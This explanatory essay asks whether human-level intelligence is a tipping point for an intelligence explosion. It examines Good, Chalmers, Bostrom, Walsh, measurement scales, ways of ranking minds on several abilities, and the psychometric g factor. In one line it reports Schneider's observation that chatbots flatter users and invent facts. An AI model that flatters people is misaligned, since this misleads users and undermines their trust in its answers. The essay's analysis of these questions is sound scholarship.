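# Is human-level intelligence a tipping point for machines? The anthropocentrism objection and the single scale of intelligence

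## What is the tipping-point claim, and what does the anthropocentrism objection say?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth of machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Many writers call it "the singularity". People who expect one often make the tipping-point claim, that machines improve only as fast as people can improve them until they pass human level, and much faster after that. Critics answer with the anthropocentrism objection, that human self-regard is the only reason to pick human level as the threshold. This dispute about speed rests on another about whether minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and whether "human level" is a point on that scale.

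The idea of a threshold comes from the statistician I. J. Good, but the word "singularity" is older. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological change and an "essential singularity" that human history seemed to be approaching. The lines later writers quote from Ulam don't mention machines overtaking people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in 1983, and Vinge's 1993 article and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book with spreading it.

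### Good's step from design to explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers tend to leave out this condition when they quote the sentence.

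Chalmers adds a step that Good left out. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed that machine, it is one of the things people can design. So it can design something more intelligent than itself, and by similar reasoning its successor can too. Human level matters to the argument because people design the first machine in the series.

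Good's definition requires a machine to far outperform everyone at every intellectual activity, so one that only equalled a good engineer would not qualify. Yet his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, not on other abilities such as writing poetry.

Good also thought that the distance from an ordinary mind to an extraordinary one was small. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of only ordinary attainments would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that double the cost would buy ultraintelligence. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), describes a longer sequence: first a machine with the latent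 intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for "a further small percentage increase in cost", a baby Newton or better. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, which he guessed would come in 1978, he expected science to develop far faster than it ever had.

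Good ranks lizards, babies and Newton on a single scale, measured only by the price of building a machine to match each one. He gave no evidence for the prices. He allowed that machines might stop improving and stay "uninspired by gifted human standards", though he thought this unlikely.

### Bostrom on the brief period of parity

The most relevant passage that critics quote comes from *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2000) argued that human-level machine intelligence leads quickly to something greater. He wrote that the period in which machines and people are about equal "will likely be brief", and that shortly afterwards people will be unable to compete intellectually. The essay has a copyright date of 2000, but Walsh cites it as a 2002 work.

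His reason was the increasing speed of hardware. If computers double in speed at least every two years, they will double at least seven times in the fourteen years after machines reach human level. That is at least a 128-fold increase, so there could then be machines that think more than a hundred times as fast as people. Better software might make this happen sooner.

In this arithmetic, the doubling time is two years both before and after machines reach human level. Parity is brief because steady exponential growth soon carries machines past the human range. Bostrom did discuss machines that design their successors, but under a separate heading. There he said that research might hit diminishing returns once the easy gains were gone, and he saw no clear way to predict whether it would. His text therefore supports a short period of parity but leaves open whether human level is a tipping point.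 It also concerns speed, and Chalmers expressly does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

### Chalmers's three levels

The term "human level" is broad, so Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He fixed the human baseline at current standards, so people with brain implants do not raise it; he counts them as artificial systems.

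These definitions use two different reference humans, meaning the person or group a machine is compared with. A machine that reasons like an average adult and one that falls just short of the most intelligent person alive both count as AI in Chalmers's sense, and neither counts as AI+. If "average" means the median, half of humanity lies between the two thresholds. Chalmers argues separately for the step from AI to AI+, and uses Good's reasoning only for the step from AI+ to AI++. In his version, the runaway growth in intelligence therefore begins above the most intelligent human, not at the average one.

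To call a machine AI+, we only need to know which of two minds is more intelligent, but to call it AI++, we have to compare two gaps, mouse to genius and genius to machine, and find the second at least as large. Chalmers acknowledges that neither term makes sense if there is no such thing as intelligence, or if it can't be compared between systems. For simplicity, he assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared, and he later tries to do without that assumption.

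### Walsh's objection

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, named the anthropocentrism objection and gave it its best-known form. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) made six arguments against the idea that a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself would grow exponentially more intelligent and soon exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The "anthropocentric" argument is one of the six.

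Walsh observes that many descriptions of the singularity treat human intelligence as a special point to pass, "some sort of 'tipping' point", and he quotes Bostrom's lines on brief parity as his example. It is not the best example, because Bostrom's doubling continues unchanged through the human level. Walsh says that human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. He then revises this, saying it would be better to think of a probability distribution than a point. People differ in intelligence, so a machine can be ahead of some of them and behind others.

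Walsh therefore complains that such arguments do not make clear which level of human intelligence a machine has to exceed before the runaway starts. Is it the average, or that of the smartest human ever? The complaint is fair against the passage from Bostrom, which refers only to "humans". It is less fair against Good, who wrote "any man however clever", and against Chalmers, who specifies which humans his levels refer to. But justifying the choice of a level is harder than specifying one, so Walsh's question still matters even for these versions.

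Walsh next appeals to the history of science. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the earth, and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. Walsh expects artificial intelligence to teach a similar lesson about human intelligence, and he concludes that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is a special tipping point. Some reply that people are special because they alone can design new intelligence, which Walsh calls circular. Whether he is right about that is a separate question, as is how much an appeal to Copernicus can prove about rates of progress.

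Walsh accepts that some level of intelligence could be a tipping point, but denies that there is a reason to expect it at the human level. It could lie well below the average adult or far above any person who has ever lived. The abstract to a later version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* describes the singularity hypothesis as placing the tipping point at the invention of machines that can recursively improve themselves, and doesn't mention human-level intelligence.

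Walsh accepted that machines would become more intelligent than people. In 2016 he predicted, "like many of my colleagues working in AI", that this was 30 or 40 years off, which puts it between 2046 and 2056. But he doubted that runaway growth would follow. Superhuman machines might improve only slowly, because people would have to do much of the programming "painfully ourselves". Evidence against his view would therefore have to be about how fast machines improve after they surpass people, not whether they surpass them.

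Some researchers who are very confident that machines will surpass humans also see nothing special about the human level. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) before companies did, says that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Goertzel and his fellow pioneers fully expected machines to surpass people one day, because they saw no reason to think of humans as the pinnacle of intelligence. Walsh would agree that the human level is no barrier, and objects only to the claim that reaching it would propel machines further.

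Walsh says he will simply suppose that intelligence exists and that people can measure and compare it on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". This supposition matters, as his own quibble about exponential growth shows. The function 2<sup>t</sup> grows exponentially, but its logarithm to base 2 is just t, which grows linearly. Whether machine intelligence grows exponentially can therefore depend on the units used to measure it. The spectrum from cockroach to human, which Walsh uses to argue against the singularity, is also a single scale of intelligence.

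### Three claims in one

The tipping-point claim has three parts. The first is that a single scale ranks all minds by intelligence. The second is that humans occupy a definite point, or at least a narrow band, on that scale. The third is that the intelligence of the best machines rises much faster once it exceeds the human level.

A person can reject any one of these and keep the others, or something very close to them.

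Someone can accept the scale of intelligence, and that humans have a definite place on it, yet still think machines will pass that place without a change of pace. Bostrom's hardware arithmetic describes this case, as does Walsh's forecast of superhuman machines that people improve by hand. Someone can also believe in an intelligence explosion but deny that it starts at human level, since, as Chalmers notes, a self-improving system far below that level could in principle set it off.

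One can just as well keep the scale and deny that humans have a definite place on it. On this view, people are spread over so much of the scale that "human level" doesn't pick out any one value. The pace of progress might still change somewhere in that spread, for instance when machines overtake the best designers of machines, but that change would depend on those designers' abilities and wouldn't show what happens when machines overtake the average adult. Walsh's remark about a probability distribution suggests this view.

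The single scale is the hardest part of the claim to give up on its own, because nothing can have a place on a scale that doesn't exist. But part of the rest survives if it is restated for a single ability, such as programming, which is Chalmers's example. Suppose no scale ranks minds as a whole, but programmers and programs differ in skill, the best human programmers have a definite level, and systems above that level can build still better programmers. The pace of improvement could then change at a human level of programming, even if general intelligence played no part. Musser gives a reason to doubt the single scale by treating the level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Those descriptions don't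 settle which is more intelligent.

Walsh takes the single scale of intelligence for granted and objects to the claims that humans occupy a definite place on it and that the pace of progress changes there. These three claims need different evidence. Test scores and measurement theory bear on whether there is a single scale, and the spread of human performance bears on whether humans have a definite place on it. Only the record of progress over time can show a change of pace.

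In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing for his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later, according to a commentary on Mondaq, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had already arrived. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* quotes him on an earnings call in late August, when he claimed it only "for many tasks" and dismissed such milestones as "kind of senseless at this point". OpenAI's charter, cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify which humans.

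## What would it take to rank minds on a single scale?

Calling a machine smarter than a person only requires ranking the two, but calling it twice as smart, or claiming that machines are getting smarter exponentially, requires more. The usual way to distinguish such claims comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the dispute to the meaning of "measurement". He used the word broadly, for any assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

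### Order, equal steps and zero

An ordinal scale fixes only an order, as when geologists rank minerals by hardness, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An interval scale also fixes which differences are equal. One can still multiply all its numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one can only multiply by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches.

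A claim makes sense on a scale only if it stays true under every change that the scale allows. Stevens used this test to decide which statistics suit which data, but it also applies to ordinary statements. The claim that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C fails the test because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are still equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86), so the claim that they are equal passes.

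| Scale | What it fixes | Changes it allows | Example | Claims about minds that make sense on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keep the order | Mineral hardness by scratching | "smarter" |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius | "improving faster than before" |
| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | "twice as smart", "doubling every year" |

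Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. An interval scale allows us to add 10 to each score, which gives 11, 12, 14 and 18. The yearly gains are still 1, 2 and 4, so progress still speeds up, but the score no longer doubles. The tipping-point claim therefore requires an interval scale but not a fixed zero. Applying Chalmers's term AI++ also requires an interval scale, while applying AI+ requires only a ranking.

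Stevens thought that intelligence tests were useful ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. If he was right, we can say that one mind is smarter than another, but not that it is twice as smart. Whether we can say that growth in intelligence is speeding up depends on how closely the tests approximate an interval scale.

Having numbers doesn't settle which type of scale one has. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe that turns any ranking into numbers. To number a person's preferences among some items, the recipe gives the first item considered any positive number, say 1. If the person prefers the second item, it gets 1.5. If the third falls between them, it gets their average, 1.25. The order of these numbers records the person's preferences, but the gaps of 0.25 between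 them come from the recipe.

IQ scores are open to the same doubt. They place a person relative to the average of a reference group, which the testers set at 100, and they have no zero. So someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, as the newsletter Notes from the Circus points out. It draws on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that psychologists had put numbers on attributes without first finding out whether they were quantities, meaning that larger amounts consist of smaller ones. Length, unlike nationality, is a quantity in this sense.

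Michell's charge is that nobody has done this work, which leaves open whether anybody could. Hardness is an encouraging precedent. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, but its steps are uneven. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. We know this only because better methods, the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop tests, put hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Researchers might find similar methods for intelligence, but the hardness tests succeeded because they gave people a new physical operation to perform, and there is not yet an agreed counterpart for minds.

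The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that software designers revived Stevens's scheme as a guide to data analysis without answering old objections to it. They are criticizing its rules about which statistics to use. Even without those rules, we can ask whether a claim about machines would stay true if somebody scored the test differently.

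### Exponential growth on a rescaled measure

If we replace each of the yearly scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 with its base-2 logarithm (the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give that score), we get 0, 1, 2 and 3. The order is the same, but exponential growth has become a steady gain of one point a year. Replacing each score *x* with 2 − 1/*x* also preserves the order, but gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so progress seems to be levelling off just below 2. If the original test was only ordinal, all three series describe the same machines equally well, and there is no further fact about whether their progress is speeding up, steady or slowing down.

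Walsh raised this quibble about units. Chalmers had raised it against his own argument six years earlier, when he admitted that for nearly any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails.

Walsh's other quibble is that exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so a "singularity" of this sort isn't one in the mathematical sense. The function 1/(1 − *t*) does have a singularity, at *t* = 1. It takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 at times 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Taking base-2 logarithms turns these scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3, but each additional point still takes half as long as the one before, and the logarithm also goes to infinity at *t* = 1.

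Other rescalings do remove the divergence. Replacing the score *x* = 1/(1 − *t*) with 2 − 1/*x* gives 1 + *t*, a straight line that reaches 2 at *t* = 1. On a purely ordinal scale, then, even a divergence to infinity is an artefact of how the levels are numbered. No rescaling changes when the machine passes each level. By *t* = 1 it has passed every level the original test scored, the later ones in quick succession. People can date these events without a unit of intelligence, but to call the pace fast they have to judge how far apart the levels are.

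Chalmers answers the rescaling problem by restricting his argument to measures that fit our intuitive ones. He wants to conclude that there will be machines far more intelligent than people in the ordinary sense, so measures that depart from that sense are irrelevant. This restriction rules out some rescalings. For example, if a mouse scores 8 and Newton scores 1,000, the formula 2 − 1/*x* changes their scores to 1.875 and 1.999. The new scores are nearly equal, which conflicts with our intuition that Newton is far more intelligent than a mouse.

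It is less clear that we can choose between the raw scores and their logarithms by intuition. Reasonable people will disagree about whether the step from a ten-year-old to an average adult is larger than the step from that adult to Newton, and many will have no opinion. Yet Chalmers sometimes relies on more than a comparison of steps. He considers the objection that many small increases might never add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. He replies that we can define the increases as ratios, and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". That requires a ratio scale, and "100 times as intelligent" has very little meaning in ordinary judgement. His formal treatment has the same problem, because he counts a number as a measure of a capacity as long as it ranks systems correctly, but then compares ratios of these numbers.

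The choice of scale also affects how the industry describes progress. Notes from the Circus quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. On this formula, if a company multiplies its spending by ten every year, its models' intelligence rises in a straight line. Altman added that the economic value of this linear rise is "super-exponential". Whether the same models show steady or explosive progress therefore depends on whether one charts their intelligence or their economic value. Without an independent unit of intelligence, the formula looks more like a choice of scale than a discovery about machines.

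### Adding up several abilities

All this assumes that each machine has one score. Minds have many abilities, so a single score has to combine them. Suppose that systems A, B and C take tests of calculation, language and planning. A scores 9, 2 and 5, B scores 4, 7 and 5, and C scores 10, 8 and 6. Their overall scores depend on how much each ability counts.

| Weights (calculation, language, planning) | A (9, 2, 5) | B (4, 7, 5) | C (10, 8, 6) |
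|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.33 | 5.33 | 8.0 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.25 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.75 | 8.0 |

A and B tie when all abilities have equal weight. A's lead over B is five times the weight on calculation minus five times the weight on language, so A ranks as smarter if calculation gets more weight, and B does if language gets more. The test scores don't determine which of the two abilities should get more weight.

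Even the tie between A and B depends on assuming that a point in calculation is worth a point in language. If the calculation scores show only the order of the minds, we could change A's 9 to 12 and C's 10 to 13 without changing that order, and A would then beat B on equal weights.

One could compare systems without units by counting the abilities in which each does better, but with three systems the results can go in a circle. Suppose that, from best to worst, the systems rank X, Y, Z in calculation; Y, Z, X in language; and Z, X, Y in planning. X then beats Y in calculation and planning, Y beats Z in calculation and language, and Z beats X in language and planning.

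Majority voting can produce the same circle, with voters in place of abilities. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explore this parallel for every adjective whose application depends on several underlying dimensions, and "intelligent" is a natural example. The parallel suggests a problem for ranking minds, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a handful of modest-looking conditions at once. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, consider the harder case in which the dimensions have different types of scale, as they do for democracy and welfare. They discuss another impossibility theorem, by Khmelnitskaya, and propose a qualitative framework for comparing across dimensions.

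A rule for combining abilities isn't always a matter of taste. Rizza describes conjoint measurement, in which researchers derive the rule for combining the parts from a ranking of the wholes. His example is research on how rats' problem-solving depends on their hunger, the amount of food they get as a reward and how much they have already learned. The psychologist Clark Hull suggested that adding a number for hunger to a number for reward, then multiplying the sum by a number for learning, could reproduce the ranking of their performances. If the rats' performances fit that pattern, the rule is a finding about rats. But the experimenters could observe which performances were better before they had any rule, and for minds in general there is no agreed overall performance to observe. That is why psychologists look for a common factor in test scores instead, and why the AI researchers Shane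 Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to derive the weights from a mathematical definition.

Ranking C first requires none of this, because C beats A and B in all three abilities. It wins on any positive weights, and it still wins if someone rescores each test separately, as long as the order on each test stays the same. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every listed ability and better in at least one. To establish dominance, we only need an ordinal scale for each ability, and we don't have to decide how much one ability is worth relative to another.

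Partial agreement about weights can produce a partial ranking, even when neither mind dominates the other. If everyone agreed that calculation matters at least as much as language, A would never rank below B, even without agreement on exact weights.

### Kelly's case against the ladder of minds

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not one dimension. He says people picture it like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius much louder, and a superintelligence louder still. He compares this with the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead up to reptiles, reptiles to mammals, and mammals to us. Biologists have given up that ladder. Every living species is the product of the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so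 a bacterium is as evolved as a person.

Kelly then asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Zoologists have many measures for many kinds of animal cognition, but none that would produce this ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. Kelly thinks machines are uneven in the same way. Google's memory is far beyond ours, yet nobody calls Google superhuman, because people do so much else better.

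The animals are good evidence against a complete ranking, but they don't show that "smarter" is meaningless for every pair of minds. One of Kelly's own predictions depends on the word having a meaning. He says that artificial minds will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He can predict that no machine will dominate people in this way only if he knows what domination would be.

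He supports the prediction with an engineer's maxim that no design can optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. The maxim is sound for designers with fixed resources, who have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. But a newer design with more resources can still beat an older one in every respect. Laptop makers trade weight against speed every year, yet a good laptop today is both lighter and faster than one from 1995. The maxim would stop machines from surpassing people in every respect only if people were so well designed that nothing could improve on them in one respect without being worse in another.

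Kelly is also sure that machine intelligence was not growing exponentially when he wrote. The resources going into AI were, but AIs were "not getting twice as smart every 3 years, or even every 10". The experts he asked said they had no metric for intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, wrote to him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so levels increase linearly, which is close to Altman's logarithm. But without a metric, Kelly's denial is as hard to support as the claim he rejects, because both assume a ratio scale on which one mind could be twice as smart as another.

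### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Kelly's catalogue of narrow experts no longer fully described AI by the time large language models arrived. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, says that general artificial intelligence already exists, in the modest sense that dogs and octopuses are generally intelligent. They combine information across topics and senses and respond flexibly to new situations, and so do chatbots. But chatbots don't behave like a normal human in all respects, which she calls "strict AGI". They write ten pages in seconds and draw on more text than anyone could read, but they also invent facts and flatter the user in ways that most adults don't. Schneider calls a system with this mixture of extreme strengths and marked deficits a savant system.

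She argues, contrary to the usual story, that strict AGI is not a stage on the way to superintelligence. To behave just like a person, a chatbot would have to get worse at what it does best, and no company has a reason to do that. A savant system could lose its deficits one by one and end up better than people at everything without ever having been their equal. People waiting for a machine that matches us as a sign that superintelligence is near may therefore never see one.

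The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on Schneider and go further. They attack the "linear model", the assumption that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They distinguish this assumption from any claim about how fast intelligence grows. Even a forecast of exponential growth presupposes the linear model, since it needs a measure of intelligence to plot on the vertical axis.

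Some critics have three complaints about "human-level intelligence" as a standard. The first is that it shifts. People thought of chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that chess was not enough. The second is that it is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. The third is that it is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", so it is unclear why humans rather than apes should be the standard. People are poor at abstract logic, hold very little in working memory and read slowly, so a standard modelled on them favours what one species happens to find easy.

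The change of mind about chess is a weak objection, since people may have learned that chess takes less intelligence than they had supposed. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop it by describing how a single scale might be built. One would divide all cognitive tasks into types, weight the types, score a system on each, and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. If a system scores 3.56 on one such model, they argue, there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. In their view, the possible goals and environments are so many, and so hard to sort into types, that no one can even count the dimensions of intelligence in a non-arbitrary way, let alone weight them.

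A small example shows how this affects the idea of passing human level. Suppose people score 5 on each of two abilities and stay there. A machine starts at 8 on the first ability and 1 on the second, and each year it gains two points on the first and one on the second.

| Year | Machine's two scores | Average, equal weights | Average, second ability weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
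| 1 | 10, 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 12, 3 | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 14, 4 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 16, 5 | 10.5 | 7.75 |

On equal weights, the machine has passed the human score of 5 by year 1. If the second ability counts three times as much, it passes in year 2. It dominates people only from year 4. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare a rise through human level on a single scale to a mountain climb, in which everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, whatever path they take. They deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. In the example, each average does have a human mark, but the machine reaches it at a different date under each weighting, even though it improves at the same steady rate throughout.

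Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose a contrast between familiar and strange intelligence to replace the ladder from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is the strangest we have met. A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities. Even within one field, it can mix insight with errors that hardly any person would make, such as an image classifier mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such an error shows only a blind spot, as optical illusions show ours, whereas on a linear model it would put the system far below us. By the same reasoning, an above-average IQ test result doesn't establish that a language model has human-level general intelligence.

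Their case against exact scores is more persuasive than their case against ranking minds at all. They concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This ranks minds in one respect, and it holds up because nearly all reasonable models agree on it. Model X and Model Y may disagree wildly about two systems with mixed profiles and still agree that an adult is more generally capable than a chess program. Their argument undermines scores such as 3.56 and any claim about growth rates that relies on them, but it doesn't undermine comparisons on which all the plausible models agree.

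### Better at everything that matters

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly soon after the essay appeared in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that Kelly could be right on every point and superintelligence could still exist, because it "only needs to outperform us" and doesn't have to be humanlike or unlimited.

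Felten's example is baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit both accurately and with power. Felten could not say how to add up these separate skills, but he didn't need to in order to rank himself below major-league centre fielders, because every one of them is far better than he is at each skill. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. This counts against Kelly's word "meaningless", and against an inference one might draw from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. A mind with a strange profile can still be ahead in every dimension. A system that scores 40, 6 and 6 on three abilities has a much odder profile than a person who scores 5 on each, but it outscores the person on all three.

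The baseball example is easy, however, because it compares professionals with an amateur. If Felten had compared two major-league players, one of whom runs faster while the other hits harder, neither would have dominated, so his test couldn't have ranked them. He expects machines to be better than us at some aspects of intelligence and worse at others "for quite a while", and he thought this had already been true for years. For that whole period, we can't use his test to determine whether machines have reached human level.

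A reader who commented on the post pointed out that we know more or less what a centre fielder's component skills are and can measure them, but questioned whether we understand intelligence as well. Comparing minds by dominance removes the need to weight abilities, but we still have to choose which abilities to list, and that choice can decide the result. If C scored 3 on some fourth ability where A scored 6, C would no longer dominate A. Adding further abilities could never restore its dominance, since A would still be ahead on that one. Similarly, people don't dominate squirrels if the list includes memory for buried acorns. So the longer the list, the harder it is for one mind to dominate another.

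Most people would respond by shortening the list, saying that the acorns don't matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would ask who they don't matter to. A list of the things that people care about brings back the human standard that the test was supposed to avoid. A list drawn up for a stated purpose is easier to defend. Someone who wants to know whether machines can replace accountants, or design better machines, may leave out acorns without being biased against squirrels.

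Dominance is also awkward for the tipping-point claim. Felten concludes that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will surpass us "not at a single point in time, but gradually", in one dimension after another. They would then dominate us only when they overtook us in the last ability on the list. If that ability is reading a stranger's mood or folding laundry, there is no reason for machine design to speed up on that day. Any change of pace would more likely have come earlier, when machines overtook people in the abilities that design work depends on.

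To rank minds by how well they design machines, people may not have to agree in advance on how much weight to give each skill. Two engineers with different mixtures of skills can each build a machine, and others can see which one works better. The results can be ranked directly, like the performances of Hull's rats, at least where the builders agree on what the machine is for.

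## Do test results show one general ability, in people and in AI systems?

Psychologists have a way to avoid choosing weights for different abilities. They give many tests to many people and check whether those who do well on one test also do well on the others. If scores rose and fell together perfectly, every positive weighting of the tests would rank people in the same order.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores do go together to a large extent. He compared schoolchildren's performance in several subjects, and their ability to tell musical pitches apart, and found that every pair of measures correlated positively. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in exact step, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such tendency. These are his figures for four of the six measures:

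| | Classics | French | Maths | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| Loading on *g* | 0.958 | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.646 |

Spearman explained the correlations by proposing that every subject draws on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on a specific ability of its own. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, gives each measure a "loading", which is its correlation with the general factor. The method sets the loadings so that the product of any two is as close as possible to the correlation between those two measures. For French and music, 0.882 × 0.646 is 0.57, which is the correlation Spearman observed. For maths and music, the product is 0.48 and the observed correlation is 0.51, the largest error in the table. The six loadings,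 one for each measure, reproduce the fifteen correlations fairly well.

Squaring a measure's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of scores between pupils) that *g* accounts for. That share is 92% for classics, 42% for music and 63% on average across the six measures. The usual figure for modern test batteries is 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). A person's scores can still be uneven. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores on both follow a bell curve, one person in three is above average on one test and below average on the other.

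### Why people's scores correlate

Nobody seriously disputes the correlations, but psychologists disagree about the cause. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would produce it. Spearman believed in both and thought of the second as a kind of mental energy. Later supporters suggested it was the speed or efficiency of the brain.

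Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, showed that test scores could all correlate positively without any general ability. He supposed that the mind consists of many small, independent units, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, people differ in the strength of each one independently of the rest, and every test uses 60 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 36 bonds, and their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Every correlation is positive and factor analysis finds a *g*, although nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of research notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, confirms that Thomson's model produces the same patterns of correlation as a factor model.

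Supporters of *g* point out that test batteries built by different people to measure different abilities yield *g* factors that correlate above 0.95. This is good evidence that *g* doesn't depend on a particular choice of tests, but it isn't evidence against Thomson's account. In the example, the total scores on two batteries of 15 tests each would correlate at about 0.96, because each battery as a whole draws on nearly all the bonds.

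Another explanation is mutualism, the view that abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, picks up more facts from books and so has more to reason with. By adulthood these abilities correlate, even if no single capacity produced them all.

Shalizi himself objects to the method. Factor analysis uses only the correlations between tests, and it always finds a general factor when those correlations are all positive, so finding one is not a further discovery. *g a statistical myth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying the myth is that *g* shows "anything more than that those tests are positively correlated". One participant thinks that Shalizi and Dalliard, a critic who defends *g*, talk past each other, because Dalliard doesn't address the point that such correlations can appear without any common factor.

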